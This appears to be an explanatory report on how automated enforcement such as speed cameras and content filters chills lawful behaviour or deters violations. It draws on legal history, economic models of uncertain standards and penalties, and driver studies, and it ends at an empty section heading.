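# How people change their behavior when automated systems enforce the rules

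## What chilling effects are and why automation may change them

Automated enforcement uses cameras, sensors or software to check whether people follow a rule, and to trigger a warning, a fine or the removal of content when something looks like a violation. Speed cameras are a familiar example. Newer systems scan social media posts, time warehouse workers and screen job applicants. People who know about such a system often change their behavior, sometimes including behavior that the rule allows.

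Suppose a nurse posts a photograph of a wound to show how to dress it. The platform's rules permit medical images. Nobody complains about the post, and no moderator writes to her. But she has heard that software scans pictures for gore and suspends accounts, so she deletes the photograph the next morning.

A chilling effect occurs when people give up permitted behavior because they fear a penalty or other harm, as the nurse did when she deleted her post. Deterrence occurs when fear of a penalty makes people give up forbidden behavior. For example, a second user of the same platform has broken its rules by posting a video of a classmate's beating to humiliate the classmate, and he deletes it after hearing the same rumor. A platform that only counted deletions could not distinguish deterrence from a chilling effect.

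The nurse also censored herself. Self-censorship means withholding or softening what one would otherwise say, so cropping the picture until nobody could learn from it would count too. Her decision was an example of anticipatory compliance, which means adjusting to a rule, or to a guess at the rule, before anyone intervenes. She had to guess because the platform publishes its ban on gore but not the score at which its software removes an image. Lawyers and social scientists have various names for such rules, but this report calls a rule opaque if its content, threshold or method of application is hidden from the people it governs. If the software had flagged her photograph, that would have been a false positive, a case the system flags as a violation when it isn't one. Enforcement is overbroad when it catches or threatens many posts like hers. The second user may have given up nothing. If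 he now shares the video in a private group, that is displacement, which means the behavior has moved elsewhere instead of stopping.

### From libel law to social conformity

American lawyers worried about chilled speech long before software enforced rules. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) traces the term to a 1951 law review article by Paul Freund. The Supreme Court then made it part of free speech law, most famously in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A newspaper advertisement had criticized the treatment of demonstrators in Alabama and got some minor facts wrong, and a jury awarded the Montgomery police commissioner $500,000. Justice William Brennan reasoned that if critics of officials had to guarantee every fact, they would hold back true statements as well as false ones, because they might doubt that they could prove them in court or fear the cost of trying. So the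 Court required officials who sued for libel to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

Courts still reason this way. *Chill* (2026), an article in the *Texas Law Review*, quotes a recent example from *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about threats. In it, Justice Elena Kagan described how a ban on some speech also deters other speech. A speaker may stay silent because she doesn't know whether the ban covers her speech, because she knows it doesn't but worries that a court will get it wrong, or because she expects to win but dreads the expense.

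The theory of chilling effects comes largely from Frederick Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), which treats them as a problem in decision theory, the study of how people choose under uncertainty. In his account, a speaker believes her speech is lawful but knows that courts make mistakes. If she is rational, she weighs the risk of wrongful punishment against the benefit of speaking, and sometimes she stays silent. Schauer accepted the "benign deterrence" of people who would otherwise break a valid law, but he was concerned that the same law would also deter lawful speech.

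Every legal system makes some errors, so it has to choose which ones to risk. Schauer held that wrongly silencing speech is worse than wrongly allowing it. Youn (2013), in *The Chilling Effect and the Problem of Private Action*, cites him for the assumption that overprotecting speech generally does less harm than underprotecting it. The *Sullivan* rule follows this logic, since the Court accepted that some careless or dishonest critics would escape liability. One reason to accept this, which *Chill* stresses, is that the audience also loses when a speaker falls silent.

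Youn herself thinks the assumption weakens when people fear harm from other private individuals. Her main example is a Washington State law that made petition signers' names public, which some signers feared would lead to harassment. Hiding the names protects the signers but deprives journalists and opponents of information they could lawfully use, so either choice can burden speech. Social media companies face a similar conflict whenever they loosen enforcement against abuse, because abuse also silences people.

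Penney accepts that chilling effects exist but rejects much of Schauer's explanation for them. He argues that people seldom know the law well enough to do the calculation, and that psychologists have gathered much evidence that people don't decide this way even when they could. He cites a review of research on deterrence that judged its effects "modest to negligible." Some chilling effects also involve no legal danger. Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell after the 2013 disclosures about US surveillance, even though reading an encyclopedia is not a crime.

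Penney's own theory starts from uncertainty. In the 1930s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary and only seemed to move, so there was no right answer, and people on their own gave widely varying estimates. When they gave their estimates aloud in groups of three, they drifted toward a shared figure, and they kept to it when Sherif later tested them alone. Penney thinks people do much the same when they are unsure whether a rule covers them or whether somebody is watching. They look for what others do or approve of, and they conform.

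Schauer predicts that a chilled speaker goes quiet, but would speak more freely if the law became clear and the courts reliable. Penney predicts that she may keep talking but say something more conventional, and that she might keep conforming for as long as she felt watched. Penney also expects an ordinary statute to have a rather weak chilling effect and a threat aimed at a particular person to have a much stronger one.

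A California border town offers the kind of case his theory suits. The introduction to Penney's later book, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, describes Chula Vista, where police have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018 and have flown some 20,000 flights. Some residents say they are afraid to use their own backyards. No law forbids sitting in a backyard, so a theory built on fear of wrongful conviction has little to work with. (How many residents actually stay indoors, nobody seems to have measured.)

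Still, Penney's case against deterrence applies less well to enforcement by machines. Much of the research he cites concerns criminal punishment, where offenders often have good reason to think they will get away with it. A camera that checks every car changes their chances. His theory is also so broad that, where abuse is the local norm, it counts joining in as a chilling effect. That may be good social psychology, but it makes the theory hard to refute. With the narrower definition, permitted behavior given up out of fear, researchers at least know what to count.

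### What a machine changes

The most obvious change is the number of actions checked. A camera can record every car on a road where a patrol officer would see only a few out of thousands. Automated systems can also act sooner. In *Automated law enforcement*, von Ungern-Sternberg (2025) discusses upload filters that block a post before anyone can read it, and cars that will not start unless the driver is sober. Such systems prevent violations instead of punishing them, so the person never gets to break the rule and argue about it afterward.

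Automated enforcement also removes an officer's discretion. An officer who sees a man cross an empty street against the light can choose to ignore it. Software applies its threshold unless somebody has programmed an exception, and the man may not know what the threshold is, whereas he could ask an officer what is allowed.

Errors also differ under automated enforcement. In a hypothetical example, a camera checks a million cars in a month, and 10,000 of them are speeding. It catches 9,000 of these, so its detection rate, the share of violations that the system notices, is 90 percent. It also wrongly flags 990 of the 990,000 cars that kept to the limit. Every flag brings a fine, for a total of 9,990 fines. The intervention rate, the share of all checked actions that lead to a warning, removal, fine or other penalty, is therefore about 1 percent.

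A system can catch nine in ten violators and still leave 99 in 100 drivers alone. But if it issues 9,900 fines and one in ten is wrong, 990 fines go to innocent people. An officer who wrote 200 tickets at the same error rate would fine about 20 innocent people. The officer's mistakes would probably vary, whereas a camera set to the wrong speed limit repeats the same mistake with every car that passes.

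A system can have a low intervention rate and still deter lawful behavior. If nervous users stop posting anything close to breaking the rules, the software has less to remove, and the rate drops. The platform's count of removals does not include the nurse's photograph. She responded to perceived risk, the chance of a penalty as the person believes it to be, which can be far above or below the true chance. Rumor can raise perceived risk even if penalties don't increase.

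### The forecast, and the case against it

In July 2026, Penney and the security technologist Bruce Schneier made one of the strongest claims yet about the chilling power of automation. In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (Schneier and Penney, 2026), they ask readers to imagine "automated speed cameras, but on steroids." Such systems would detect littering, jaywalking or any other offense, link it to the offender's government record and impose a fine immediately. Schneier and Penney argue that surveillance, personalization, uncertainty and authority each make people conform, that the effect grows as a system combines more of them, and that AI would combine all four. They expect less dissent and creativity, and eventually a halt to social progress.

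They support that last step with the examples of same-sex relationships and marijuana, both once illegal and widely thought immoral. Opinion changed first and the law followed. They argue that this could happen only because some people broke the law, and that complete enforcement would have left no counterculture to learn from.

This serious argument mixes deterrence from illegal acts with the chilling of legal ones. People who gave up a forbidden relationship for fear of the police were deterred, and the harm came from effective enforcement of a bad law. Von Ungern-Sternberg adds that societies have an interest in some breaches of the law, and that automated enforcement can impede legal change. All of this could be true even if cameras didn't stop people from doing what is already legal. The claim that they do needs testing, and the essay offers little measurement of it. It does quote Larry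 Ellison, the head of the software company Oracle, who predicted approvingly that constant surveillance would keep citizens "on their best behavior."

The opposing view is that automated enforcement mostly stops violations and leaves lawful behavior alone. A driver doing 45 under a posted limit of 50 has no reason to slow down for a camera. A machine with a known threshold may even be easier to live with than an officer whose decisions depend on mood. Many people will not know that the system exists, or will ignore a penalty they have never seen anyone receive. Penney's own evidence that people seldom know the law also supports this view, as does his expectation that ordinary statutes have only weak chilling effects. He acknowledges the skeptics, among them the law professor David Sklansky, who in 2014 found little empirical evidence that surveillance chills behavior.

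The US Supreme Court has also sounded skeptical of chilling effects at times. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it ruled against lawyers and journalists who said that fear of interception had made them avoid confidential conversations, because it found their injury too speculative. In other cases, as *Chill* shows, the Court has struck down laws for chilling speech without proof that they did, once remarking that it is "never easy to prove a negative." These rulings are poor evidence for or against chilling effects, since the judges relied mostly on intuition.

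### Telling the two apart

To tell whether a camera chills as well as deters, researchers have to measure both permitted and forbidden behavior. If the camera only deters, speeding should fall while drivers already under the limit carry on as before. If it also chills, some of those drivers will slow down further or avoid the road. Avoiding the road might be displacement, though, so researchers also have to count cars on the next road. They need a comparison group too, because behavior can change for reasons unrelated to the camera. The best way to get one is to assign enforcement at random. Where that isn't possible, researchers look for a natural experiment, a study that uses an outside event or cutoff in place of random assignment.

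Many studies instead ask people how their behavior has changed. After news broke in 2018 that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, researchers surveyed more than 2,200 American social media users. According to Penney's introduction, 42 percent said the scandal had changed what they did on Facebook. A quarter said they censored their posts, 19 percent said they posted less, and 10 percent said they had deleted or deactivated their accounts. These reports may be accurate, but the question is leading, people remember their own habits badly, and respondents who disapprove of Facebook may overstate what they did. Questions about intention are weaker evidence still, because it is easy to say one would stay silent, and the situation may never arise.

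Records of behavior avoid most of the problems with self-reports because they don't depend on users' memories or their wish to look principled. A log shows whether someone stopped posting, and on what day. Penney (2020), in *Measuring surveillance chill and other regulatory impacts at scale*, argues for using such data, collected in bulk, to address a shortage of systematic studies. But a log doesn't show why the posts stopped. Page views may fall because readers are afraid or because they are bored, and a person may delete a photograph out of fear or because she dislikes it. Surveys can help find the reason, provided that researchers have first established from the records that behavior changed.

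## How a small chance of punishment can change behavior

Schauer's speaker weighs the risk of a penalty against the benefit of speaking. In economists' version of this choice, a person acts if the benefit exceeds the expected penalty, which is the perceived risk times the size of the penalty. The expected penalty is the average amount she would lose per act if she took the same chance many times.

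Suppose a post that comes close to breaking a platform's rules is worth 10 to its author, and her account, with its followers and ten years of pictures, is worth 5,000. She thinks the post has a 0.5 percent chance of losing her the account. Her expected loss is 25, which is more than the post is worth, so she doesn't publish it, even though by her estimate 199 of 200 such posts would leave her account intact.

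She needn't be timid to hold back, and her estimate of the risk may be exactly right. But a small error in it can change her decision. She would post if she thought the risk was below 0.2 percent, or one in 500. If the true chance is one in 1,000, her expected penalty is only 5, and an error of less than half a percentage point has kept her from making a worthwhile post.

The economics dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) traces the argument for combining heavy penalties with a small chance of punishment to Jeremy Bentham and a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. If an offense does 100 of harm and the authority catches one offender in ten, a fine of 1,000 means that offenders can expect to pay 100 on average, which equals the harm. Because catching people is expensive, the authority can save money by catching half as many and doubling the fine.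 Polinsky and Shavell add that if people dislike risk, the best fine may be well below the largest possible one.

Software weakens the case for heavy penalties because it makes checking easier. But a platform may start to check every post while keeping the penalties it chose when it caught few offenders. The expected penalty then rises sharply, even though the written rules stay the same.

It is less clear that people multiply the chance of a penalty by its size. Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, ran a laboratory game in which participants could take money and other players decided whether to punish them based on uncertain evidence. Potential violators responded strongly to the probability of punishment they expected, but not to the size of the sanction. If people behave this way outside the laboratory, the author described above would respond to the 0.5 percent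 chance of punishment but give too little weight to the 5,000 penalty, and the calculation would overestimate how much a rare, severe penalty deters people.

### When the innocent also pay

Now suppose the software makes mistakes. It checks every post, and each flag brings a penalty of 100. It flags 90 percent of forbidden posts and wrongly flags 10 percent of permitted ones. The expected penalty is then 90 for a forbidden post and 10 for a permitted one, a difference of 80. If the false positive rate rises to 40 percent, the difference shrinks to 50. Polinsky and Shavell give a general formula in which a person breaks the rule if she gains more than p × (1 − a − c) × f, where p is the chance of detection, f is the fine, a is the chance that a guilty person escapes after detection, and c is the chance that an innocent one pays. Both kinds of error weaken the incentive to comply.

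An author can also avoid the penalty by not posting. With 10 percent false positives, she gives up any permitted post worth less than 10 to her, and with 40 percent, any worth less than 40. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in desirable activities at all. False positives can therefore lead some users to break the rule and others not to post.

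Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested how errors in punishment affect stealing among students in Milan. In their first study, 48 students could each take 10 euros from a stranger, and the fine was also 10 euros. When every thief paid the fine and nobody else did, 29.2 percent stole. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81.3 percent stole. When every thief and half of the students who hadn't stolen paid the fine, 86.5 percent stole.

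A second study with 144 other students found a wider gap: 75.0 percent stole when half of the thieves escaped, and 91.7 percent stole when half of the honest students were fined. Rizzolli and Stanca think ordinary dislike of risk explains the gap. When they adjusted the students' starting money to allow for this, wrongful fines weakened deterrence no more than wrongful escapes did. An error rate of one half is extreme, though, and the students could only steal or not steal, with no option to leave the game. The experiment therefore shows that false positives weaken deterrence, but not how many people they would discourage from lawful activity.

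### When nobody knows where the line is

The nurse with the wound photograph, by contrast, didn't know the score at which the software would act. Suppose she can crop the picture to lower its gore score. Each point she leaves in makes the picture more instructive and adds 1 to its value to her, up to a score of 60, where the whole wound is visible. Any picture above the platform's threshold gets her a strike, which subtracts 30. If she knows the threshold is 50, she crops to exactly 50, because going to 60 would gain her 10 but lose her 30.

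Now she knows only that the threshold is between 45 and 55, with every value equally likely. Each point she goes above 45 gains her 1 but raises her risk of a strike by ten percentage points, which is an expected loss of 3. So she stops at 45. If the threshold is 50, she has given up five points that the platform allows.

But suppose the threshold could lie anywhere from 20 to 80. Each point above 20 now adds less than two percentage points to the risk of a strike, an expected loss of 0.5, or half of what she gains from that point. Although a little uncertainty made her too careful, this much makes her stop trying to comply, and she posts the whole wound despite a two-in-three chance of a strike.

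The logic comes from *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper that contains the model behind their better-known 1986 article. One of its examples is a railroad whose sparks may set fire to the neighbors' fields. The railroad can save money on spark prevention, but a court will later decide how much risk was reasonable, and if the railroad took more than that, it pays for all the harm.

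When the railroad takes a risk x, it gains a benefit B(x) and causes others harm L(x). With probability F(x), a court finds the risk too high and makes the railroad pay for the harm, so its expected gain is B(x) − F(x)L(x). At the level of risk that would be best for society, the railroad has two opposing incentives. It escapes liability with probability 1 − F(x), so it bears only part of any extra harm, which encourages carelessness. But slightly lowering the risk also improves its chance of paying nothing, which encourages too much care. The second incentive is stronger if F′(x)L(x) is larger than [1 − F(x)]L′(x), where the prime marks how fast each quantity rises with x. F rises steeply when the possible standards are close together, and slowly when they are far apart.

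Much of the excess caution comes from the size of the penalty for a slight violation. Calfee and Craswell show that if the railroad owed only for the harm above the permitted level, a small overstep would cost it almost nothing and it would have no incentive to overcomply. By the same reasoning, users should be more nervous on a platform that closes accounts over a marginal image than on one whose penalties start small. Even if courts are as likely to err toward leniency as toward strictness, the railroad can still end up too careful, and a dislike of risk makes it more careful still. Becker's advice to raise penalties when few offenders are punished can therefore backfire, and in some of these cases the right correction is to lower them.

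Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, found much the same pattern in a laboratory. Participants overcomplied only when the standard's variability was low, and they undercomplied as it increased. This suggests that making a rule more opaque doesn't always make people more cautious. Even minimal variability also made individual choices erratic, which the model doesn't predict.

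*Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, an article in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, argues that uncertainty can also be useful. People have different compliance costs, but a known standard leads many of them to behave the same way. If the standard is vague, their behavior varies more, partly because each person guesses at it from their own situation. This worsens incentives for people with middling costs but improves them for people at the extremes, which may benefit society overall.

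### An authority that punishes nobody

In these examples people respond to a fixed policy. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models an authority, such as a government, employer or platform, that can also change its policy in response to people. Each person has a level of desired dissent between 0 and 1 and decides how much of it to express. The authority's tolerance is the level of dissent up to which it punishes no one, and its severity is the size of its punishment. Its surveillance is the chance that it notices even the mildest dissent. Stronger dissent is easier to notice, so the chance of detection is surveillance + (1 − surveillance) × expressed dissent. A person's boldness is how much she values expressing herself compared with avoiding punishment.

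Take a tolerance of 0.3, a surveillance of 0.2, a severity of 1 and a population whose boldness is 2. Punishment is uniform, meaning that every violation brings the same penalty. A woman with a desired dissent of 0.5 would gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 by speaking her mind instead of stopping at 0.3. The authority would notice her with probability 0.6, so her expected penalty is 0.6, and she cuts back to 0.3. A man at 0.9 would gain 1.2 against an expected penalty of 0.92, so he defies the authority. The cutoff between them is

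(boldness × tolerance + surveillance × severity) ÷ (boldness − (1 − surveillance) × severity),

which here is 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.67. Everyone between 0.3 and 0.67 says exactly as much as the authority tolerates, and everyone above 0.67 says what they like. An outsider would hear the obedient and the radical, and might conclude that nobody held a view in between.

Proportional punishment grows with the distance past the limit, as many speeding fines do. With the same numbers, it makes nobody cut back. If severity rises to 3, moderates between 0.3 and about 0.44 speak freely, while more radical people soften what they say to 0.44. A uniform penalty applies in full at the first step over the limit, so only people who want to go much further will risk it. With proportional punishment, the first step brings only a small penalty, but both the chance of detection and the penalty rise with each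 further step.

Daymude and colleagues also prove that for any population there is a policy that silences everyone. Under this policy, the authority tolerates nothing, sees everything and threatens a penalty larger than anyone is willing to bear. In the example, a uniform penalty above 2 would be enough. If people believe the threat, they express no dissent and the authority never punishes anyone.

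Real authorities can't usually begin with such a policy, so the researchers simulated one that adjusted its policy gradually. It faced 100,000 people, changed one setting at a time, and kept a change only if it lowered the combined burden of dissent and punishment. In one run, the authority at first became more tolerant because punishing nearly everyone was too great a burden. Then its tolerance fell and its surveillance and severity rose, and people gave up a little expression at a time. By round 5,000, it had suppressed almost all dissent. Against bolder populations, the authority often never reached suppression and ended up allowing nearly everything.

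By the definitions used so far, most of this is deterrence, because the woman at 0.5 gives up speech that the authority forbids. Calling it deterrence doesn't make the loss any less serious when the forbidden speech is criticism of a government. A chilling effect occurs when people misjudge the tolerance. Someone who wants to go to 0.3, which the authority permits, but believes the tolerance is 0.2 will stop at 0.2. The results still hold if people act on noisy estimates of the policy instead of its true values.

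The model assumes that everyone decides alone, so it leaves out the conformity that Penney considers central. The researchers have only preliminary results for people who influence one another. In the model, people also don't learn from punishment or become bolder with practice. They either know the policy or have an estimate of it, but the model doesn't explain where a bad estimate comes from. The researchers also have no data to test the model. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows*, no method can predict what people would have done without the authority. The historical cases the researchers cite, such as Hong Kong users who deleted posts after a new security law, fit the model but would also fit Penney's theory.

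### Filters that change what people post

Moderation can also silence people whose posts the software would never remove. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) models a platform that removes only toxic posts, regardless of their politics and with no false positives. Users belong to either a majority or a minority camp. They post partly for the reactions they expect, and they tend to dislike even polite posts from the other camp. When the platform removes toxic posts, the remaining posts face less competition and reach more readers. Most of a minority creator's new readers are opponents, and the dislike the creator expects from them can discourage posting.

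Suppose the camps split 70 to 30, readers give ideology a weight of 0.6 and toxicity 0.4, and creators weigh likes and dislikes equally. Readers from the creator's own camp like a civil post 50 percent of the time and dislike it 25 percent of the time. For readers from the other camp, the figures are 20 and 55 percent. The average reaction per reader is then +0.07 for a majority creator and −0.17 for a minority creator. A larger audience therefore makes the majority creator more eager to post and the minority creator less eager.

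With this 70/30 split, moderation encourages civil creators in one camp and discourages those in the other when the weight on ideology is between about 0.36 and 0.83. Moderation encourages both groups below that range and discourages both above it. So the minority may post less after a platform tightens its rules even if the software isn't biased against it and its members don't fear the platform. They fear other users, which is a new form of Youn's problem of private harm.

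Showing posts mostly to readers who agree with them protects minority creators from hostility but shrinks their audience. Where moderation is weak, it also encourages toxic members of the minority. Bao and Liu assume, somewhat pessimistically, that the platform can remove toxic posts but not toxic replies. They expect that moderating replies would weaken the effect without removing the mechanism behind it. They also treat toxicity as a fixed trait, so in their model moderation can't improve the climate by teaching abusive users to behave.

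Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025) take a more favorable view of filters in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*. In their model, users shift their posts toward a harmful trend to get attention, though misstating their opinions also has a downside for them. If posts are placed on a line with the trend to the right, a user whose honest opinion is at 0.4 might post at 0.9 to attract readers. If a filter blocks everything past 0.6, he stops at 0.6, which is closer to his honest opinion.

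The filter reduces distortion but also removes posts. Ahmadi and colleagues examine this tradeoff in a simple case, with posts spread evenly over a disc, by moving the cutoff from one side to the other. As the cutoff loosens, more posts stay on the platform, while the reduction in distortion first grows and then shrinks. The reduction is largest when the cutoff runs through the middle of the posts, where many users would otherwise have drifted across it. In general, finding the best compromise is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case, so the researchers approximate it.

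How attractive this is depends on what counts as distortion. If a user's honest opinion is past the cutoff and he tones it down to get through, Ahmadi and colleagues count the change as a benefit, but he might call it self-censorship. Their users also know exactly where the cutoff is, so they can stop right at it. If they had to guess, as the nurse did, many would stop well short of it, and the filter would change posts it was not meant to affect.

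### Predictions for real systems

If people multiply the chance of being punished by the size of the penalty, halving the penalty should bring back as many borderline posts as halving the chance. Baumann and Friehe's result suggests instead that milder penalties would change little. Whether penalties grow with the offense should also matter. If they do, small violations should be common. If every violation carries the same penalty, people should cluster just inside the limit, while a few go far beyond it.

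Publishing an exact threshold should let people who had stayed too far below it move closer, provided that their guesses about it were roughly right. If their guesses were far off, publishing it should mainly reduce violations. Perceived risk should affect behavior more than the true risk does, at least at first, so a hidden camera that nobody has heard of should have no effect on behavior.

Experience should correct such mistakes, but only slowly when penalties are rare. With a risk of 0.5 percent per post, an author has about a 61 percent chance of making 100 posts without losing her account. With a risk of 0.1 percent, her chance is about 90 percent. She can therefore learn little about which risk she faces from a clean record of 100 posts. If fear keeps her from posting at all, she has no record to learn from. Drivers who pass the same speed camera every morning learn much faster, so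 exaggerated fears should fade sooner on the road than on a platform that rarely closes accounts.

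## Drivers and speed cameras

Speed cameras enforce an unusually clear rule. Signs give the limit, the speedometer shows the driver's speed, and most drivers have a fair idea of the penalty. So if cameras made people give up lawful driving as well as speeding, secrecy about the rules couldn't fully explain why. Researchers have been measuring the cameras' effects since the early 1980s.

### Speeds and crashes

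Speed cameras strongly deter speeding. The British College of Policing's *Speed cameras* summarizes a meta-analysis that pooled 51 studies from Britain, Australia, the United States and elsewhere. At sites with cameras, the share of vehicles over the limit fell by 52 percent and the average speed by 7 percent, compared with sites without them. Collisions fell by 19 percent, and severe or fatal ones by 21 percent.

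Amancio, Cecy Gadda and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of speed cameras in reducing speed*, gathered 94 studies of speed alone and pooled the 13 with suitable data. The average reduction was 7.57 km/h (95 percent confidence interval 4.66 to 10.48). Almost all the variation between the studies came from real differences between them rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on any one road.

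Recent reports from California show bigger changes. In San Francisco, dangerous speeding fell by 84 percent at camera sites over 18 months, as Tingson reported in *San Francisco speed cameras reduce dangerous speeding by 84%, city says* (2026). Oakland found a 70 percent fall in speeding, according to Rudick's *New Report Underscores Success of Speed Cameras in Oakland* (2026). Both cities were judging their own programs, and the figures cover only camera sites. San Francisco has 33 such sites (Rudick, *More Evidence San Francisco's Enforcement Cameras Reduce Speeding*, 2026).

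The crash figures should be treated with more caution than the speed figures, because officials often put cameras where there have been many crashes, and a place that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, with or without a camera. Gallagher and Fisher (2017) make this point about red-light cameras in *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks*, but it applies to speed cameras too.

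Deterrence seems to fade once cameras are removed. Some studies in the 2026 review kept measuring after police took the cameras away. The effect vanished at once in some of them and lasted for days in others. Speeding in Toronto rose 480 percent after the city removed its cameras, according to Carscoops' *Toronto Pulled Its Cameras And Speeding Jumped 480%. The Math Says Relax* (2026), although an increase that large can start from a very small number of speeders.

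### Slowing for the camera and speeding up again

Many drivers brake just before a speed camera and speed up after it, which traffic researchers call the kangaroo jump. Some then go faster than they were before the camera, apparently to make up for lost time. This behavior displaces speeding a few hundred meters down the road. In the Brazilian study *Do speed cameras reduce speeding in urban areas?*, by Oliveira and colleagues, 40 percent of drivers were speeding 200 meters past a camera, compared with 33.6 percent on similar roads without cameras. However, the city may have put its cameras on roads where people already drove faster.

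In *Impact of Speed Limit Enforcement Cameras on Speed Behavior*, Amancio, Gadda and colleagues (2024) studied how drivers behave around speed cameras. They put video cameras and a GPS receiver in the cars of 32 volunteers in Curitiba, in southern Brazil, without telling them what the study was about. They recorded 992 trips but kept only those on similar four-lane streets with a 60 km/h limit, where no traffic light or speed bump stood within 200 meters of the speed camera and no car ahead was holding the driver up. This left 13 drivers, 16 speed cameras and 116 trips.

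These drivers averaged 50.9 km/h 100 to 150 meters before the camera, 50.2 at the camera, and 51.6 at the same distance beyond it. They slowed by only 0.7 km/h, or a little over 1 percent, and then sped up by twice as much. This small reduction is doubtful, because the statistical tests treated each second of driving as a separate observation, although several seconds came from the same trip.

The effect was tiny partly because few drivers were speeding in the first place. Only two trips exceeded 60 km/h at the camera, even briefly. Amancio and colleagues suggest that drivers in Curitiba may simply be comfortable below that speed. They also point out that these streets have the city's densest enforcement, so people may drive steadily in case there is another camera ahead. If so, the cameras could have a wide effect that comparing speeds just before and after each one would not show.

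Marciano, Setter and Norman (2015), in *Overt vs. covert speed cameras in combination with delayed vs. immediate feedback*, found much larger jumps in a driving simulator. They had 58 students at the University of Haifa drive the same 24-kilometer road on three days. The limit was 50 km/h on the first and last six kilometers and 90 km/h in between. Speeding at any of ten places along the road reduced the student's pay. Half the students could see the cameras, while the other half saw only signs at the start announcing a camera zone. Some students in each half heard a camera shutter as soon as they were caught, and the rest got an email about two days later.

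| Median speed (km/h) | Limit of 50 | Limit of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cameras, whole road | 52.6 | 84.6 |
| Visible cameras, whole road | 82.8 | 101.3 |
| Within 150 meters of a visible camera | 52.4 | 79.7 |
| Between visible cameras | 87.6 | 105.1 |

Students who could see the cameras slowed down near them and sped almost everywhere else. By the third day, they drove even faster between cameras. Students whose cameras were hidden didn't know where they could speed without being caught. Those who heard the shutter stayed close to the limit from the first day, while those who had to wait for an email did so only from the second.

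A median speed of 82.8 km/h on a road with a limit of 50 suggests that some students hadn't noticed the sign, as Marciano and colleagues admit. Speeding and sudden braking are also more tempting in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt. On real roads, the meta-analysis summarized by the College of Policing found no evidence that hidden and visible cameras differ in their effect on speeding or collisions. This is a good reason to doubt the size of the difference in Haifa, though many studies of real traffic also found the braking.

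The most widely publicized figures on braking are much weaker. Wunelli (2015), an insurance data company, used more than a billion miles of driving data and announced that 80 percent of the British speed cameras it investigated had hard braking, and that braking increased sixfold on average there. It defined hard braking as a loss of at least 6.5 mph within one second. ITS International's *New analysis finds speed cameras may create bad driving behaviour* lists Wunelli's criteria, which included more than 25 braking events within 50 meters of the camera and a higher share of braking there than in the next 50 meters. Sites that meet these criteria are bound to show a cluster of braking near the camera. Over enough traffic, 25 events is also a very low threshold, and most hard braking doesn't end in a crash.

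Some drivers keep their speed down even after they pass a camera. Several studies in the 2026 review by Amancio and colleagues found lower speeds away from the camera too, although the reductions were smaller than at the camera. Drivers also made fewer "kangaroo jumps", in which they brake for a camera and then speed up again, where cameras stood close together, perhaps because doing this repeatedly is tedious. Cameras therefore prevent some speeding on nearby stretches of road but also shift some speeding there, and the balance between these effects depends on the road.

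### Four kinds of driver

Corbett and Simon ran 12 surveys of 6,879 English drivers between 1993 and 1996 and sorted the drivers' reactions to speed cameras into four types (*The effects of speed cameras*, 1999). Conformers said they normally kept to the limit anyway, so cameras would make no difference to them. The deterred had slowed down to avoid getting caught. Manipulators slowed for the camera and accelerated afterward, and defiers kept driving well above the limit.

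Manipulators were the youngest group and had the most accidents. They believed they knew where the cameras were and how to pass them without being fined. Defiers reported the highest speeds and were the most likely to dismiss the risk of being caught. Even so, most people in both groups said they supported cameras.

But on other roads, some manipulators and defiers behaved like the deterred, perhaps because they knew those roads less well. This suggests that the types partly reflect what drivers know about a particular camera, not just fixed personalities. It also fits the idea that perceived risk matters more than true risk. In the town of Eastleigh, the authorities put up camera warning signs but no cameras. Six months later, more than half of the drivers who had room to slow down said they were driving more slowly.

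Paying a fine seemed to have the strongest effect. Among drivers caught by a camera on one road in the Thames Valley, 26 percent said they had normally kept below 31 mph there before the fine, and 87 percent said they did so afterward. But most of them had sped by accident, and some had thought the limit was higher. These drivers may have slowed down more because they learned the limit from the ticket than because they feared another fine.

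These numbers come mainly from what drivers said about themselves, and people who have just paid a fine have a reason to say they have reformed. The surveys are therefore better evidence that the four reactions exist than of how much drivers slowed down.

### Measuring speed over a distance

An average-speed system makes the kangaroo jump useless because it measures speed over a whole stretch of road. One camera records a car's number plate at the start and another records it at the end, and the system divides the distance by the time between them. If the cameras are four kilometers apart and the limit is 80 km/h, a lawful trip takes at least three minutes. A driver who takes two minutes and 24 seconds has averaged 100 km/h, even if he braked in front of both cameras.

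*How effective are speed cameras and average speed checks?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, reports that average-speed checks reduced crashes by 30 percent and serious or fatal crashes by 56 percent, compared with 19 and 21 percent for ordinary camera enforcement. The numbers come from separate meta-analyses, so part of the gap may reflect the kinds of road involved. In the 2026 review, most of the average-speed systems were on rural roads, where traffic tends to be faster and drivers can slow down more.

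Average-speed systems also make car speeds more uniform, as one would expect if drivers stop braking and accelerating around individual cameras. In two studies from the review, the spread of car speeds (the standard deviation) fell by 26 and 33 percent on Italian roads with an 80 km/h limit.

Even so, after falling sharply at first, speeds on the Italian roads partly recovered. Montella and colleagues, whose work the review cites, thought drivers had noticed that the system didn't always issue fines. The authorities issued them only during certain hours, which they kept secret, and drivers who sped repeatedly without a ticket could work out that the risk was lower than they had feared. Ten studies in the review found a similar partial recovery with various kinds of cameras. In a few others, speeds stayed down or kept falling.

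### Watching the dial and stopping for the light

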